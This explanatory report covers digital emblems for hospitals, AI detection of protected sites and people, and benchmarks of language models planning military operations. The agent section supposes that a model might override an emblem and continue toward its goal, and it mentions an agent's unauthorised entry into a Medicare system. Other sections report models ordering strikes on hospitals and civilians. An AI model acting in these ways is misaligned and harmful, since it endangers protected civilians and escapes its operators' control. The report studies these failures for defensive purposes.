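Liskij and colleagues designed Oblivious Digital Tokens to prove that a particular device is protected, even if State A controls the network and all the ordinary software on the device. For this to work, State B must already have a small scout program running on the device.

1. **Install a sealed program.** A neutral organization such as the ICRC puts a program in a walled-off part of the hospital computer's processor, which even the operating system cannot alter. The program creates a signing key, and the organization certifies it.
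2. **Open a connection.** State B's scout program opens an ordinary encrypted connection to a server that State B controls. The connection uses TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic.
3. **Measure the memory.** The sealed program takes part in every TLS connection from the computer. It uses the connection's secret to choose unpredictable places in the memory of whichever program opened it, reads the contents and condenses them into one number, called the witness.
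4. **Compare.** State B's server knows what the scout's memory should contain, perhaps because the scout has sent it a copy. It works out the expected witness and tests whether the two numbers match.
5. **Verify the signature.** The sealed program signs its reply. If the signature is genuine and the numbers match, the scout and the sealed program are on the same device, so the device is protected.

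The third step defeats a false address. If the scout were on a military computer, the sealed program on the hospital's computer would have no scout memory to read. State A would have to copy the memory across before the reading finished, without knowing which parts to copy. Pausing the sealed program to gain time would leave a trace that invalidates the result.

The comparison in the fourth step keeps the witness secret. Let *w* be the device's witness, *e* the value that the server expects, and *g* a public element of a mathematical group in which exponents are very hard to recover. The device sends a random element *u*. The server picks a secret random number *s* and sends *v* = *g*ˢ*u*ᵉ. The device picks its own secret number *t* and returns two values:

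*y* = *g*ᵗ and *z* = *v*ᵗ*u*⁻ʷᵗ

The server then checks whether *z* equals *y*ˢ. Substituting for *v* gives *z* = *g*ˢᵗ*u*⁽ᵉ⁻ʷ⁾ᵗ, while *y*ˢ = *g*ˢᵗ. The two are equal only if *e* = *w*. Otherwise the extra factor *u*⁽ᵉ⁻ʷ⁾ᵗ looks random to the server, which learns only that its guess was wrong.

State B's server hides *v* in the random number that every TLS server sends when a connection starts. An encoding makes *v* indistinguishable from random bits. The sealed program also behaves identically in every connection, so State A cannot tell a check from a visit to a website.

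Liskij and colleagues built a prototype on a laptop. Over 1,000 runs, setting up a connection took an average of about 164 milliseconds with the sealed program and 20 without it. They also used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to show that if a check succeeds, the scout and the sealed program are on the same device. The proof assumes that the walled-off part of the processor is secure, but researchers have extracted secret keys from such hardware. State A could use a stolen key to copy the token to other machines.

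| | ADEM | Oblivious Digital Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What it marks | A domain name or internet address | One physical device |
| Where State B checks | From outside, with a directory lookup | From inside, after entering the device |
| A forged signature | Resists it | Resists it |
| A military computer using the hospital's address | Does not resist it | Resists it |
| Military traffic relayed through the hospital | Does not resist it | Resists it |
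| Equipment | A domain name, keys and a web certificate | A processor with Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone |

Many machines cannot meet the tokens' hardware requirement. Intel is dropping SGX from new PC processors, though it is keeping it in server chips, and the method does not work on cloud virtual machines. The prototype also disrupted connections to servers that use OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because OpenSSL no longer supports the type of message that carried the token.

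A more basic objection is that State B has to break into a hospital's computer to learn that the computer is protected. Breaking in can do damage, and few attackers can do it unnoticed. Liskij and colleagues suggest using both systems, checking first from outside with ADEM. State B would then enter only machines that showed no emblem or whose emblem it doubted, and the token would give it a second chance to stop before causing harm.

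### Why a failed check proves nothing

A valid emblem is evidence of protection, but a missing or invalid one is very weak evidence against it. The law protects a hospital whether or not it displays an emblem, and a check can fail for many reasons. The hospital may never have adopted the system, removed its emblem out of fear, or missed a renewal. The server may have no domain name to look up. Someone may have tampered with the reply, and changing a single bit of an ADEM signature makes the emblem invalid. A token check also fails if the server expected the wrong memory contents.

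Suppose a country has 100,000 servers, 1,000 of them medical, and 200 of the medical servers carry emblems. A randomly chosen server has a 1 percent chance of being medical. If an attacker looks it up and finds no emblem, the chance falls only to 0.8 percent, because 800 of the 99,800 servers without emblems are medical. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from a missing emblem. That would change only if nearly every hospital used emblems and lookups rarely failed.

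Software should never record "not protected" after an emblem check. It can record that it found a valid emblem, found one it could not verify, found none, or could not complete the lookup. After any of the last three, the attacker still has to find out by other means what the target machine is used for.

### Does marking a hospital make it a target?

Criminals and hostile states could use emblems to find victims. Duguin calls humanitarian organizations "easy targets" because they are exposed to criminals who extort money from anyone and governments that oppose their work. Unstable funding can also make it hard for them to invest in cyberdefense. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that displaying an emblem may sometimes make an attack more likely.

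Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, answered this objection in Swissinfo. When states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, but he says "the opposite proved true". The comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who shot at an ambulance in 1864 had to be within sight of it, whereas a ransomware gang can query millions of domain names from another continent and may never be identified. The Ukrainian medics who took off their red crosses also thought being visible made them less safe.

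The added risk depends on what the hospital marks. Its public website already carries its name, so an emblem there reveals little. But an emblem on a backup server with an uninformative name would let a gang know that the server belongs to a hospital and may hold data worth a ransom. A hospital could begin by marking systems that are already easy to identify and leave the obscure ones unmarked until it has evidence about how attackers respond.

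Removing an emblem later may not undo the exposure. Anyone can save a copy of a public directory record, and the certificate logs that make ADEM accountable keep a permanent trace of the hospital's key. Oblivious Digital Tokens need no public listing, but the sealed program sends a signed token to nearly every server the computer contacts, so the operator of any of those servers could learn that the computer is protected.

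An emblem is meant for attackers who want to comply with the law, or at least avoid the consequences of hitting a hospital, and there may be many of them. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which militaries that reviewed every strike for legality still harmed civilians, the vast majority because of human error. Those incidents involved physical weapons, and nobody appears to have a comparable count for cyberattacks. An emblem will not stop attackers who do not care about the law, and ICTjournal's *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (2026) points out that it does not replace ordinary security measures, so a marked hospital needs the same defenses as before.

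### The state of the work in late 2026

No digital emblem is in official use. The IETF set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. According to the IETF's announcement, the group must produce three documents in strict order: requirements, an architecture, and a protocol for finding and checking emblems through DNS. The group planned to issue its last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025. At a meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026, it was still dealing with those comments and wanted to begin on the architecture (IETF, 2026).

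Basic design choices were still open at that meeting. Mahy (2026), one of the group's chairs, asks in the slides *Dimensions of DIEM architecture* how to verify signatures, whose domain should hold the records, and how to support offline use and undetectable checks. Jensen (2026), in *DIEM Architecture Example*, proposes a minimal emblem with only a name, a type and a payload. Whether it also needs authorization or undetectable checking would depend on the kind of emblem. The group's charter requires a domain name for every marked asset, but a participant quoted in the IETF's *Minutes interim-2025-diem-01* (2025) argued that practical work would need internet addresses as well.

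The newest drafts on the IETF's list date from 6 July 2026, and no later ones appear to be public. Linker's two ADEM drafts, which are one person's proposals and have not been adopted by the group, were due to lapse on 19 July unless renewed. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has begun two work items on digital emblems, and the IETF has invited it to contribute to the group's work. If the two bodies published incompatible standards, an attacker would have to check for both kinds of emblem.

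On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented an ADEM prototype, developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, at the physics laboratory CERN in Geneva. Several national Red Cross societies had already tested it, according to Swissinfo, which gives no results. The ICRC expects the next phase of testing and refinement to take several years. Part of the code is public, and adem-wg's *adem-proto* warns that it does not yet fully follow the specification. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the project still has to decide who may certify that an organization is humanitarian.

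Microsoft intends to help with the experiments and build the signal into tools for defenders, ICTjournal reports. That could help a security team avoid disrupting a hospital by mistake, but the emblem can serve its main purpose only if armies build the check into their attack software, and none appears to have announced that it will. In November a World Internet Conference summit in Wuzhen, China, honored the project as an outstanding case, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). The award shows some political interest but adds no technical results.

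States also have to write the emblem into law. According to Swissinfo, they could amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already defines technical signals such as the flashing blue light, or negotiate a fourth additional protocol, which would be a longer and more complex route. Gisel says either change would make the existing rules on emblems apply in full, including each state's duty to suppress misuse.

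Amending the annex looks easier than adopting a new protocol, but it would not bind the United States, Israel or Iran, which have capable cyber forces and are not parties to the Protocol. A new protocol could be open to them, though they might not join. Existing law already protects hospitals' computers without either change.

### Could the same marks cover buildings and vehicles?

Fainchtein and colleagues define an asset to include places and physical objects, and their possible uses include marking aircraft, hazardous cargo and wetlands. For the emblems of the Geneva Conventions, however, their draft covers only digital services. Extending the draft to a clinic or an ambulance raises problems that a signature cannot solve.

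The first problem is finding the emblem. DNS returns records for a name, but a drone operator has only a position on a map or a vehicle on a screen, not the domain name associated with it. Someone would have to build an index that returns every emblem for a given area. A force could download the whole index before an operation and search its own copy, which would work offline and reveal nothing about its targets. The index would resemble a no-strike list that protected organizations sign and update themselves.

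Digital emblems are harder to check on moving vehicles. In Rosenberg's proposed data model, a cryptographic seal covers a record's fixed facts but not its live satellite coordinates, which change too often. An ambulance's seal would prove that a hospital owns a vehicle with a certain name, but not that this is the vehicle on the operator's screen. The sender could sign every position report, but that would require power, a connection and a protected key in the vehicle, and the report could still be false. Even for buildings, Rosenberg asks whether records should describe the protected area in two dimensions or three.

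The Whiteflag protocol identifies places by position instead of domain name. It is an open format for short messages about protected places, dangers and emergencies in a war or disaster. A message marking a field clinic gives the type of sign, the clinic's position, the time and how long the message applies. The sender posts it to a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold and nobody can change without others noticing. All sides can read the same messages, and no single organization runs the network.

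This design meets some of the requirements for a digital emblem well. An army can keep its own copy of the blockchain and search it without anyone noticing, and the permanent record makes it hard for a commander to deny that a notice was available. But an emblem must also be removable, and a clinic that went into hiding could cancel its message but not erase it. A signature shows only who sent a message, so an aid group could still enter the wrong coordinates.

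Devitt and colleagues propose combining the Whiteflag protocol with AI in a network called PAUSE. One of them, Timo Schless, helped to develop Whiteflag. The AI would merge Whiteflag messages with other sources, such as sensor data and social media, and give more weight to sources that have proved reliable. They describe their paper as a first step, with trials still to come, and acknowledge that communications in war zones are intermittent. Without a connection, a clinic could not post a message and a drone could not receive updates.

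### What an AI agent would have to do

Fainchtein and colleagues say that validators can be technical systems, and they require every type of emblem to specify how a check should affect the validator's behavior. ADEM's procedure ends when it returns a result, so an agent's developer has to specify how the agent should act on that result.

The agent would have to check each machine for an emblem before first contacting it, because even a scan or a login attempt can disrupt fragile medical equipment. One check at the start of a task is not enough, since an agent may move through dozens of machines that nobody listed in advance. The agent should also repeat the check during a long operation, in case a hospital has published an emblem since the last check.

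An ordinary program should check emblems, not the language model that plans the agent's actions. Verifying a signature is a fixed calculation, and a model that only reads a record may accept a forged one. The same program should control the agent's network access and block the connection when it finds a valid emblem. If it only passed the result to the model, the model could recognize the hospital, weigh the emblem against its assigned goal and continue anyway. The agent should have no permission to change the block. If the program cannot verify an emblem, it should put the agent's action on hold.

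Operators also need to know when a system spares a target because of its emblem. Hinck and colleagues describe a drone that does this while it has little contact with its base. Its operators might never find out, and even if they did, they could struggle to establish whether the target was entitled to the emblem. Hinck and colleagues consider this a valid reason for armies to resist making drones respect emblems. An agent could reduce the problem by recording the emblem, the result of the check and the time, and reporting them when it can. It should keep that log on its operator's systems, because a log on the target would reveal the check.

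Devices inside a hospital are the hardest for an agent to identify. An infusion pump or a scanner usually has no public domain name, only a private address that works within the building. Mahy lists private addresses among the assets that the IETF group has yet to decide how to represent. An agent that entered through an unmarked connection could therefore find hundreds of unmarked medical devices. A cautious rule would extend the hold to the whole local network once any machine on it showed a valid emblem. On networks that a hospital shares with other users, this rule would produce false alarms that a person would have to resolve.

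An emblem would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach. The emblem system was still a prototype in June 2026, an insurer's data portal might not qualify for an emblem, and the laws of war do not govern a company's agent in peacetime. A simpler rule that forbids agents from entering any system without the system owner's permission would have covered the case. Most commercial agents need that rule far more than an emblem check. The emblem matters for military and intelligence agents, whose operators deliberately send them into other people's systems.

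## Judging unmarked people and places from context

A clinic that opened yesterday in a rented house may not be listed as protected or marked with an emblem, and most civilians never are. To spare them, a system has to work out their status from what its sensors show.

A system has to get two steps right to recognize that an unmarked person or place is protected. It must perceive what is there, such as a building with a playground or a man lying on his side, and then judge its legal status, such as whether the building is a civilian school or the man is out of the fight. Published tests tend to cover only one of these steps.

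| What the system must infer | What a camera may show | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a building | Layout, a playground, ambulances at a door | Whether armed forces are using it now, and how |
| Role of a person | Clothing, a weapon, a stretcher, movements | Whether the person belongs to an armed force or is taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Surrender | Raised hands, a dropped rifle, a white cloth | Whether the person clearly means to surrender and has stopped fighting |
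| Injury | Lying still, crawling, blood | Whether the person is unable or unwilling to fight on |
| Change over time | New walls, different traffic, an empty yard | Whether the earlier use has ended |

### Schools and hospitals from above

Studies of satellite images often report an F1 score. It combines precision *P*, the share of a program's detections that are right, with recall *R*, the share of real sites that it finds:

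*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both parts are high. The missed-detection rate is 1 − *R*.

*Functional Map of the World* (2017) introduced a dataset of more than a million satellite images and reported early results for individual kinds of site. Each model received images with the site already outlined and had to name its function. The best model's F1 score was 0.97 on wind farms, 0.66 on military facilities, 0.56 on educational institutions and 0.46 on hospitals. If its precision and recall on hospitals were equal, it missed more than half of them. From above, a hospital often looks like any large building with a parking lot, as do many offices, on which the model scored only about 0.2.

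Another model in the same study received no images, only details such as the country, the time and the camera's angle. It scored 0.01 on hospitals but 0.43 on military facilities, so in that collection these details alone were a strong clue that a site was military. A model that learns such a shortcut may label a clinic as military because of its region. Coverage of war zones was also uneven. The collection had 18,750 image sequences from the United States and 1,224 from Syria, but only 132 from Sudan, 35 from Afghanistan and 19 from the Palestinian territories.

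School detectors have improved much since then, partly because UNICEF, the UN children's agency, wants to help connect every school to the internet and many governments do not know where all their schools are. Kenya has coordinates for about 7,000 of its estimated 33,000 schools. In *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024) trained models for ten African countries to decide whether a 300-meter square contained a school. On the test images, recall ranged from 92.2 percent in Namibia to 99.7 percent in Senegal, and precision ranged from 87.2 percent in Malawi to 97.0 percent in Kenya.

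Those images were easier than the real landscape, because the team had removed any where the school was missing or looked just like the buildings around it. They then ran the Senegal model on the whole country, with a somewhat higher confidence threshold. It found 6,983 of the 9,033 schools on the government's list, or 77 percent. The list had wrong coordinates for some of the rest, so the share the model missed is probably below 23 percent, by an unknown amount. The model also marked 5,369 places not on the list, an unknown mixture of unrecorded schools and mistakes. Models transferred best to neighboring countries, and those trained on few schools, like Botswana's, transferred less well. An army entering a new country therefore cannot rely on a score measured elsewhere.

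A more recent test used American aerial photographs. Elmimouni, Fourati and Alouini (2026), in *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning*, first trained a detector on thousands of images that software had labeled, then refined it on a few that people had labeled. With 50 of these it found 66.7 percent of the schools, and with 100 it found 85.5 percent, at a precision of 78.2 percent. It still missed about one school in seven, although the team had kept only pictures in which the school was unmistakable. (A detection counted only if its box overlapped the school well, so some of the misses may be badly drawn boxes.)

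The same study shows why a buyer should never accept a recall figure alone. Another detector, SatlasNet, reached 89.3 percent recall with 100 images before the team tuned it, but its precision was 3.5 percent. It was marking buildings in general, and about 28 of every 29 detections were wrong. A targeting system with precision this low would trigger so many holds that its users would soon ignore them.

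Neither school-detection project tested for the mistake that matters most in targeting, taking a school for a barracks. Elmimouni and colleagues used hospitals, supermarkets and parking lots as non-schools, while Tingzon and colleagues used hospitals, churches, hotels, offices and random points in populated areas. Confusing a hospital with a school would do no harm in targeting, because both are protected. A developer needs a test set whose non-schools are barracks, depots and headquarters.

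Hospitals appear to be harder to identify than schools. *Identifying every building's function in large-scale urban areas with multi-modality remote-sensing data* (2024) classified 1.6 million buildings in Shanghai with an overall accuracy of 81.8 percent. Accuracy was relatively high for educational buildings and relatively low for public-health buildings, because public-health buildings are rare and have few distinctive features. Surroundings can help identify such buildings. *NARA* (2026) infers a building's function from its outline on a map and from what lies around it, without using images. It scored an F1 of 0.90 on educational buildings, up from 0.73 for an earlier method. On civic and community institutions, whose function is often ambiguous, it doubled the earlier score but reached only 0.52.

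General vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can classify a scene without special training. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) found that they generally beat models built for satellite images on two standard tests. One of these, EuroSAT, uses images with 10-meter pixels and categories of land such as forest and residential area, so a high score on it is no evidence that a model can find a hospital. The best closed model tested was GPT-4o, released in 2024. Newer models may do much better, but no results for the latest ones on hospitals or schools appear to be public.

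Detecting change is a separate skill. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, pairs of satellite images from before and after natural disasters. Its counts of buildings in the earlier images matched the true numbers fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, but its counts of destroyed buildings had an *R*² of only 0.11. That model is long out of date, but a better one could still miss a change in a building's use, because the roof may look the same. Soldiers may move into a school overnight, or displaced families into a barracks. Repeated images help because they show who comes and goes. In *Functional Map of the World*, judging each site from several images instead of one raised one model's average F1 score from 0.67 to 0.72.

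### Wounds and surrender

Much of the work on finding injured people from the air comes from disaster rescue. *Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (2023) describes several methods. One detects the chest movements of people lying on the ground, another detects fallen people at any angle and allows for shadows, and a third combines a multispectral camera with radar to tell injured people from camouflaged people who are pretending. These studies mostly concern collapsed victims who cannot move. On a battlefield, a wounded soldier may crawl or sit up with a rifle across his knees, while a healthy one may lie still to avoid being seen.

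Hinck and colleagues propose adapting pose estimation, in which a program classifies a person's state from posture. Developers would define the signs of injury and surrender, collect and label daylight and infrared video, and train a model small enough to run on a drone. The model would give a yes-or-no answer, and the drone would then alert its operator or abort. The proposal includes no trained model or accuracy figure. Its example pictures show how difficult it is to judge a person's state from posture, since some are of wounded or dead soldiers and others are of soldiers hiding.

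One proposal is to take some of the video from the internet. However, attackers choose which drone clips to post, so the training data would include few cases in which a crew held its fire. Often nobody will have confirmed whether the person shown was wounded, so many of the labels would be guesses. Military archives would be a better source if medical or capture records could confirm what happened to each person.

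There is even less evidence on recognizing surrender, and no published accuracy figure appears to exist. Devitt and colleagues include basic signs of surrender among the recognition problems they call "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Red crosses are at the easy end. Surrender is harder because it is a sequence of actions, and a single image may show a surrendering man with his hands down as he climbs out of a trench. The signs can also be very small in an image. A raised forearm is about one pixel wide in the earlier example of a zoomed camera with 9 centimeters to a pixel.

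An agreed signal would make surrender easier to recognize. In late 2022 Ukraine's military published a video telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. A program could learn a fixed routine like that more easily than every way a frightened person might give up. But it would have to accept the routine as surrender without requiring it, since a soldier who has never seen the video can still surrender.

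### Applying the law to written facts

A system that knows there is a clinic beside an ammunition store must still decide how to act on that information. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models do this. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. They disguised the countries and places, then asked nine models to plan an operation.

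Three experts in military law turned the rules into checklists, and three AI models used those checklists to grade each plan by majority vote. The compliance score is the share of legal tests that a plan passed. A second score measures how many of the applicable legal constraints the answer mentioned.

| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused | Constraints mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
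| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

Of the violations, 38 percent involved disproportionate force, 27 percent protected sites and 19 percent indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Most of the rest involved the use of restricted weapons.

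Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to recognize the constraints, because models that mentioned more of the constraints also broke fewer of them. The three small models often ordered strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Asking for explicit reasoning raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that have a reasoning mode, apparently because they wrote out the legal limits before choosing a plan.

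This explanation fits the small models better than the large ones. The closed models typically misjudged whether civilian harm would be excessive, which can happen even when a model has correctly identified everyone at risk. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a more capable model may be better at both tasks. A more direct test of whether models fail to respect constraints they recognize would be to count how many of the answers that mentioned a constraint broke it anyway.

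Compressing the small models sharply reduced their compliance. A drone with a poor radio link may have to carry its own model, and engineers can save memory by storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. This cut the compliance of Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, by about three quarters, from 31.0 to 7.5 percent, but cut its score for tactical quality by only about two fifths. The other two small models showed the same pattern. A buyer therefore has to test the compressed version that the drone will carry. Even after compression, the small models took an average of 17 to 20 seconds to answer, while the study's limit for a tactical decision was 5 seconds.

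Models also handled missing and conflicting information poorly. When the testers removed 60 percent of the sentences in each scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.52. Models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. If the text no longer described the civilians nearby but still gave troop numbers, they often based the plan on the troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to choose one and ignore the other. The doubt rule requires caution in these cases, so a developer should not expect a model to apply it without a separate mechanism.

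GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less often in the ones it answered. The closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet states, although the violence was comparable.

These figures come from text scenarios that already described the scene, so a system working from images would add its own errors. The graders were GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which were also among the nine models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, GPT and Claude each agreed with human experts on 25, and DeepSeek agreed on 23. Grading errors of that size could explain the 3.5-point gap between the top two models, but not the much wider gap between the large and small models. The tests took place in January and February 2026. The leading models have since been replaced, and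 no results for their successors appear to be public.

### Models that chose a hospital from a menu

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran a test in which a language model could hardly fail to recognize civilian targets, because the menu of actions named them. Each of 90 simulations had six imaginary nations in an air conflict, all played by the same language model. Over 14 turns, each nation chose up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The civilian targets were a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

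| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

These were failures to respect protected sites, not to recognize them, because the models picked targets from a menu with labels such as "Civilian Hospital". The choices also became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks, and the average for the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test based on a single plan, such as *WARBENCH*, would miss this increase.

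The percentages count runs with a breach, so longer runs would have produced higher figures. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in only about 1 or 2 percent of its opportunities. An airport can also have military uses, so not every breach is as clear as a strike on a hospital. The models were playing national leaders in a fictional crisis and may have treated it as a game. All three are now old, and no repeat of the experiment with current models appears to be public. Their successors may well behave better, but a buyer would need test results to confirm it.

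### The Kabul drone strike

People also make these judgments badly. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August they saw one stop at a building they linked to the militant group Islamic State, and drones followed it for about eight hours.

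The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. He gave lifts to colleagues and loaded containers into the car. The people watching thought the containers held explosives, but a New York Times investigation found that they held water he was taking home. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

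The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake on 17 September. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but Said thought only someone looking for a child would have noticed. This was a failure of recognition, since the crew believed they were stopping a bomber.

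A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence was. Suppose that one of 5,000 white Corollas on the roads carried a bomb, and that observers saw three suspicious signs, each of which would appear with 90 percent of bombers and 10 percent of ordinary drivers, independently of the others. About five innocent drivers would show all three signs, so a car showing them would have about a 13 percent chance of holding the bomb. Someone who already suspects the driver is likely to count ordinary errands as signs, which makes the real chance even lower.

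Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the crew's assumptions. Software could do part of that job if it described the video without being given the suspicion. If a model's instructions include "suspected bomber follows", it may well describe the containers as possible explosives, and the models in *WARBENCH* likewise tended to settle on one account and drop the rest. A tester can measure this effect by showing a model the same footage twice, once with the suspicion and once without, and comparing the descriptions.

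### Can a machine make these judgments at all?

In a 2020 article on autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Elliot Winter divided the task of distinguishing lawful targets from protected people into observation, recognition (here meaning little more than identifying what the sensor has picked up) and judgment. Few people dispute that machines can observe, since cameras work at night and do not get tired. Error rates can settle how well a machine identifies objects, but the disagreement about judgment is deeper.

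The British group Article 36 argues in *Targeting people* (2019) that legal categories such as "direct participation in hostilities" are too fluid to encode, because applying them takes value judgments about a particular situation. Detecting a gun would not be enough to make someone a target, even combined with the person's clothes, gestures and location. The group points to American "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose behavior fitted a pattern. In practice, such patterns left civilian men of "military age" less protected than other civilians.

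*WARBENCH* offers evidence for both sides. A model that complies 92 percent of the time can evidently apply many legal rules to stated facts, contrary to the view that machines cannot do this at all. But human experts had first broken the law down into specific checklist items. Five models that graded answers with these checklists agreed with the experts 89 percent of the time on average. Agreement fell to 71 percent when the models used their own legal judgment, and they wrongly condemned 20 percent of the lawful decisions, up from 6 percent. The sample was only 27 scenarios, but the result supports Article 36's point that the hard part is deciding what the rule means in a new case.

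Supporters of the technology can fairly answer that it should be compared with people, whose judgment can be as poor as it was in Kabul. But nobody appears to have tested soldiers and models on the same cases under the same time pressure, so it is unclear which judges better. Article 36 also rejects the promise that a future system will solve the problem, and thinks nobody should accept new weapons until they improve on existing conduct.

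Some of the group's objections concern who should decide to kill, and they would still apply if a program scored perfectly on accuracy tests. Commanders may spare an enemy soldier whom the law allows them to kill, and the group argues that a program that matches people to a profile leaves no room for that choice. It also argues that when someone is killed, another person should be able to give the reasons and answer for them. The group therefore calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

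Most of these objections apply much less to a machine that can only order a pause than to one that selects people to attack. If the first kind of machine raises a false alarm, it delays an attack. If it misses a protected person or site, the decision stays with the people who already had it. An imperfect detector of children or stretchers could therefore be worth having, even if a detector of "combatants" never is.

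Users may begin to treat the absence of a warning as permission to fire. Article 36 describes a similar shift with weapons that operate in a cleared zone, where anyone who remains may have to prove that they are not a target. A display that reads "no civilians detected" can encourage the same mistake. As with emblems, the system should also report how well its sensors could observe the area and for how long.

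## Handling false emblems and manipulated inputs

People can falsify lists, emblems and scenes. An army may disguise an ammunition truck as an ambulance so that the enemy's system raises a false alarm, treating the truck as protected and sparing a lawful target. Making an ambulance look like a military truck can cause a missed detection. Fewer people gain from that, but they include an attacker who wants an excuse to fire and a third party who wants the attacker blamed for a massacre.

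| Evidence | Making a military object look protected | Making a protected object look military |
|---|---|---|
| List | Registering a depot as a clinic, or keeping a hospital's entry after an army moves in | Deleting a clinic, changing its function code or shifting its coordinates |
| Emblem | Painting a red cross on an army truck, or copying a digital emblem to a command server | Removing or covering a mark, or jamming a radio signal |
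| Scene | Dressing fighters as medics, or adding a sign that misleads a model | Planting weapons or military signs beside a clinic |

### Misuse and perfidy

Article 38 of Additional Protocol I forbids any improper use of the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. An army breaks this rule if it parks an ammunition truck under a red cross, even if nobody gets hurt. Perfidy is narrower, because the deceiver must also betray the enemy's trust in order to kill, injure or capture. Soldiers who drive up to a checkpoint in an ambulance and open fire commit perfidy. Under Article 85, perfidious use of the emblem is a war crime if it is willful and causes death or serious injury. Camouflage and decoys are lawful, so an army may hide a tank from an enemy's detector, but not with a red cross.

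On 2 July 2008, Colombian military intelligence officers posed as an international aid group and tricked the FARC, a guerrilla army, into handing over 15 hostages. One officer wore a bib with a red cross and the French words for "International Committee Geneva". President Álvaro Uribe admitted this two weeks later, according to a CNN report reproduced in ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem*. He said the officer had put on the bib out of fear when he saw how many guerrillas were waiting at the landing site. But the military source who showed CNN photographs of the bib said they were taken just before takeoff. Swissinfo's *ICRC “deplores” improper use of emblem* reports that Colombian television later broadcast video of the bib from before the operation began, and that the ICRC spoke of an apparently "deliberate misuse". Uribe apologized to the ICRC but indicated that the officer would face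 no official sanction.

This conflict was internal, so Additional Protocol I did not apply. But Human Rights Watch (2008) pointed out that Protocol II, which covers internal conflicts and binds Colombia, also prohibits combatants from using the emblem. An emblem detector would not have helped the guerrillas, because it could have correctly detected the red cross on the bib but could not have determined whether the man wearing it was entitled to it.

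### How often people misuse emblems

Nobody appears to know what share of the emblems on display are false. The best counts concern misused buildings, whether or not they had an emblem. Tamanini (2015), in *Health Care in Danger*, analyzed incidents that ICRC teams recorded in 11 countries from 2012 to 2014. Of 1,222 incidents at health facilities, 222 were takeovers. In 114 of these, the intruders forced the facility to serve them, for example to treat their wounded. In 60, they occupied the facility or set up a base there. In 39, about 3 percent of the facility incidents, they installed weapons or launched attacks from it. The ICRC calls its data the "tip of the iceberg" and does not consider them representative.

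Takeovers continue, and the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports them in seven countries and territories in 2025. Almost half of the takeovers were in Myanmar, where the army occupied hospitals that its opponents then attacked and seized.

*Terrorists Use of Ambulances for Terror Attacks* (Jasani, Alfalasi and colleagues, 2020) reports 20 attacks that used ambulances, all as vehicle bombs, in a global database covering 1970 to 2018. All but one came after 2001, and the deadliest, in Kabul in 2018, caused more than 100 casualties. Tamanini also describes a clearly marked ambulance used in an arrest raid.

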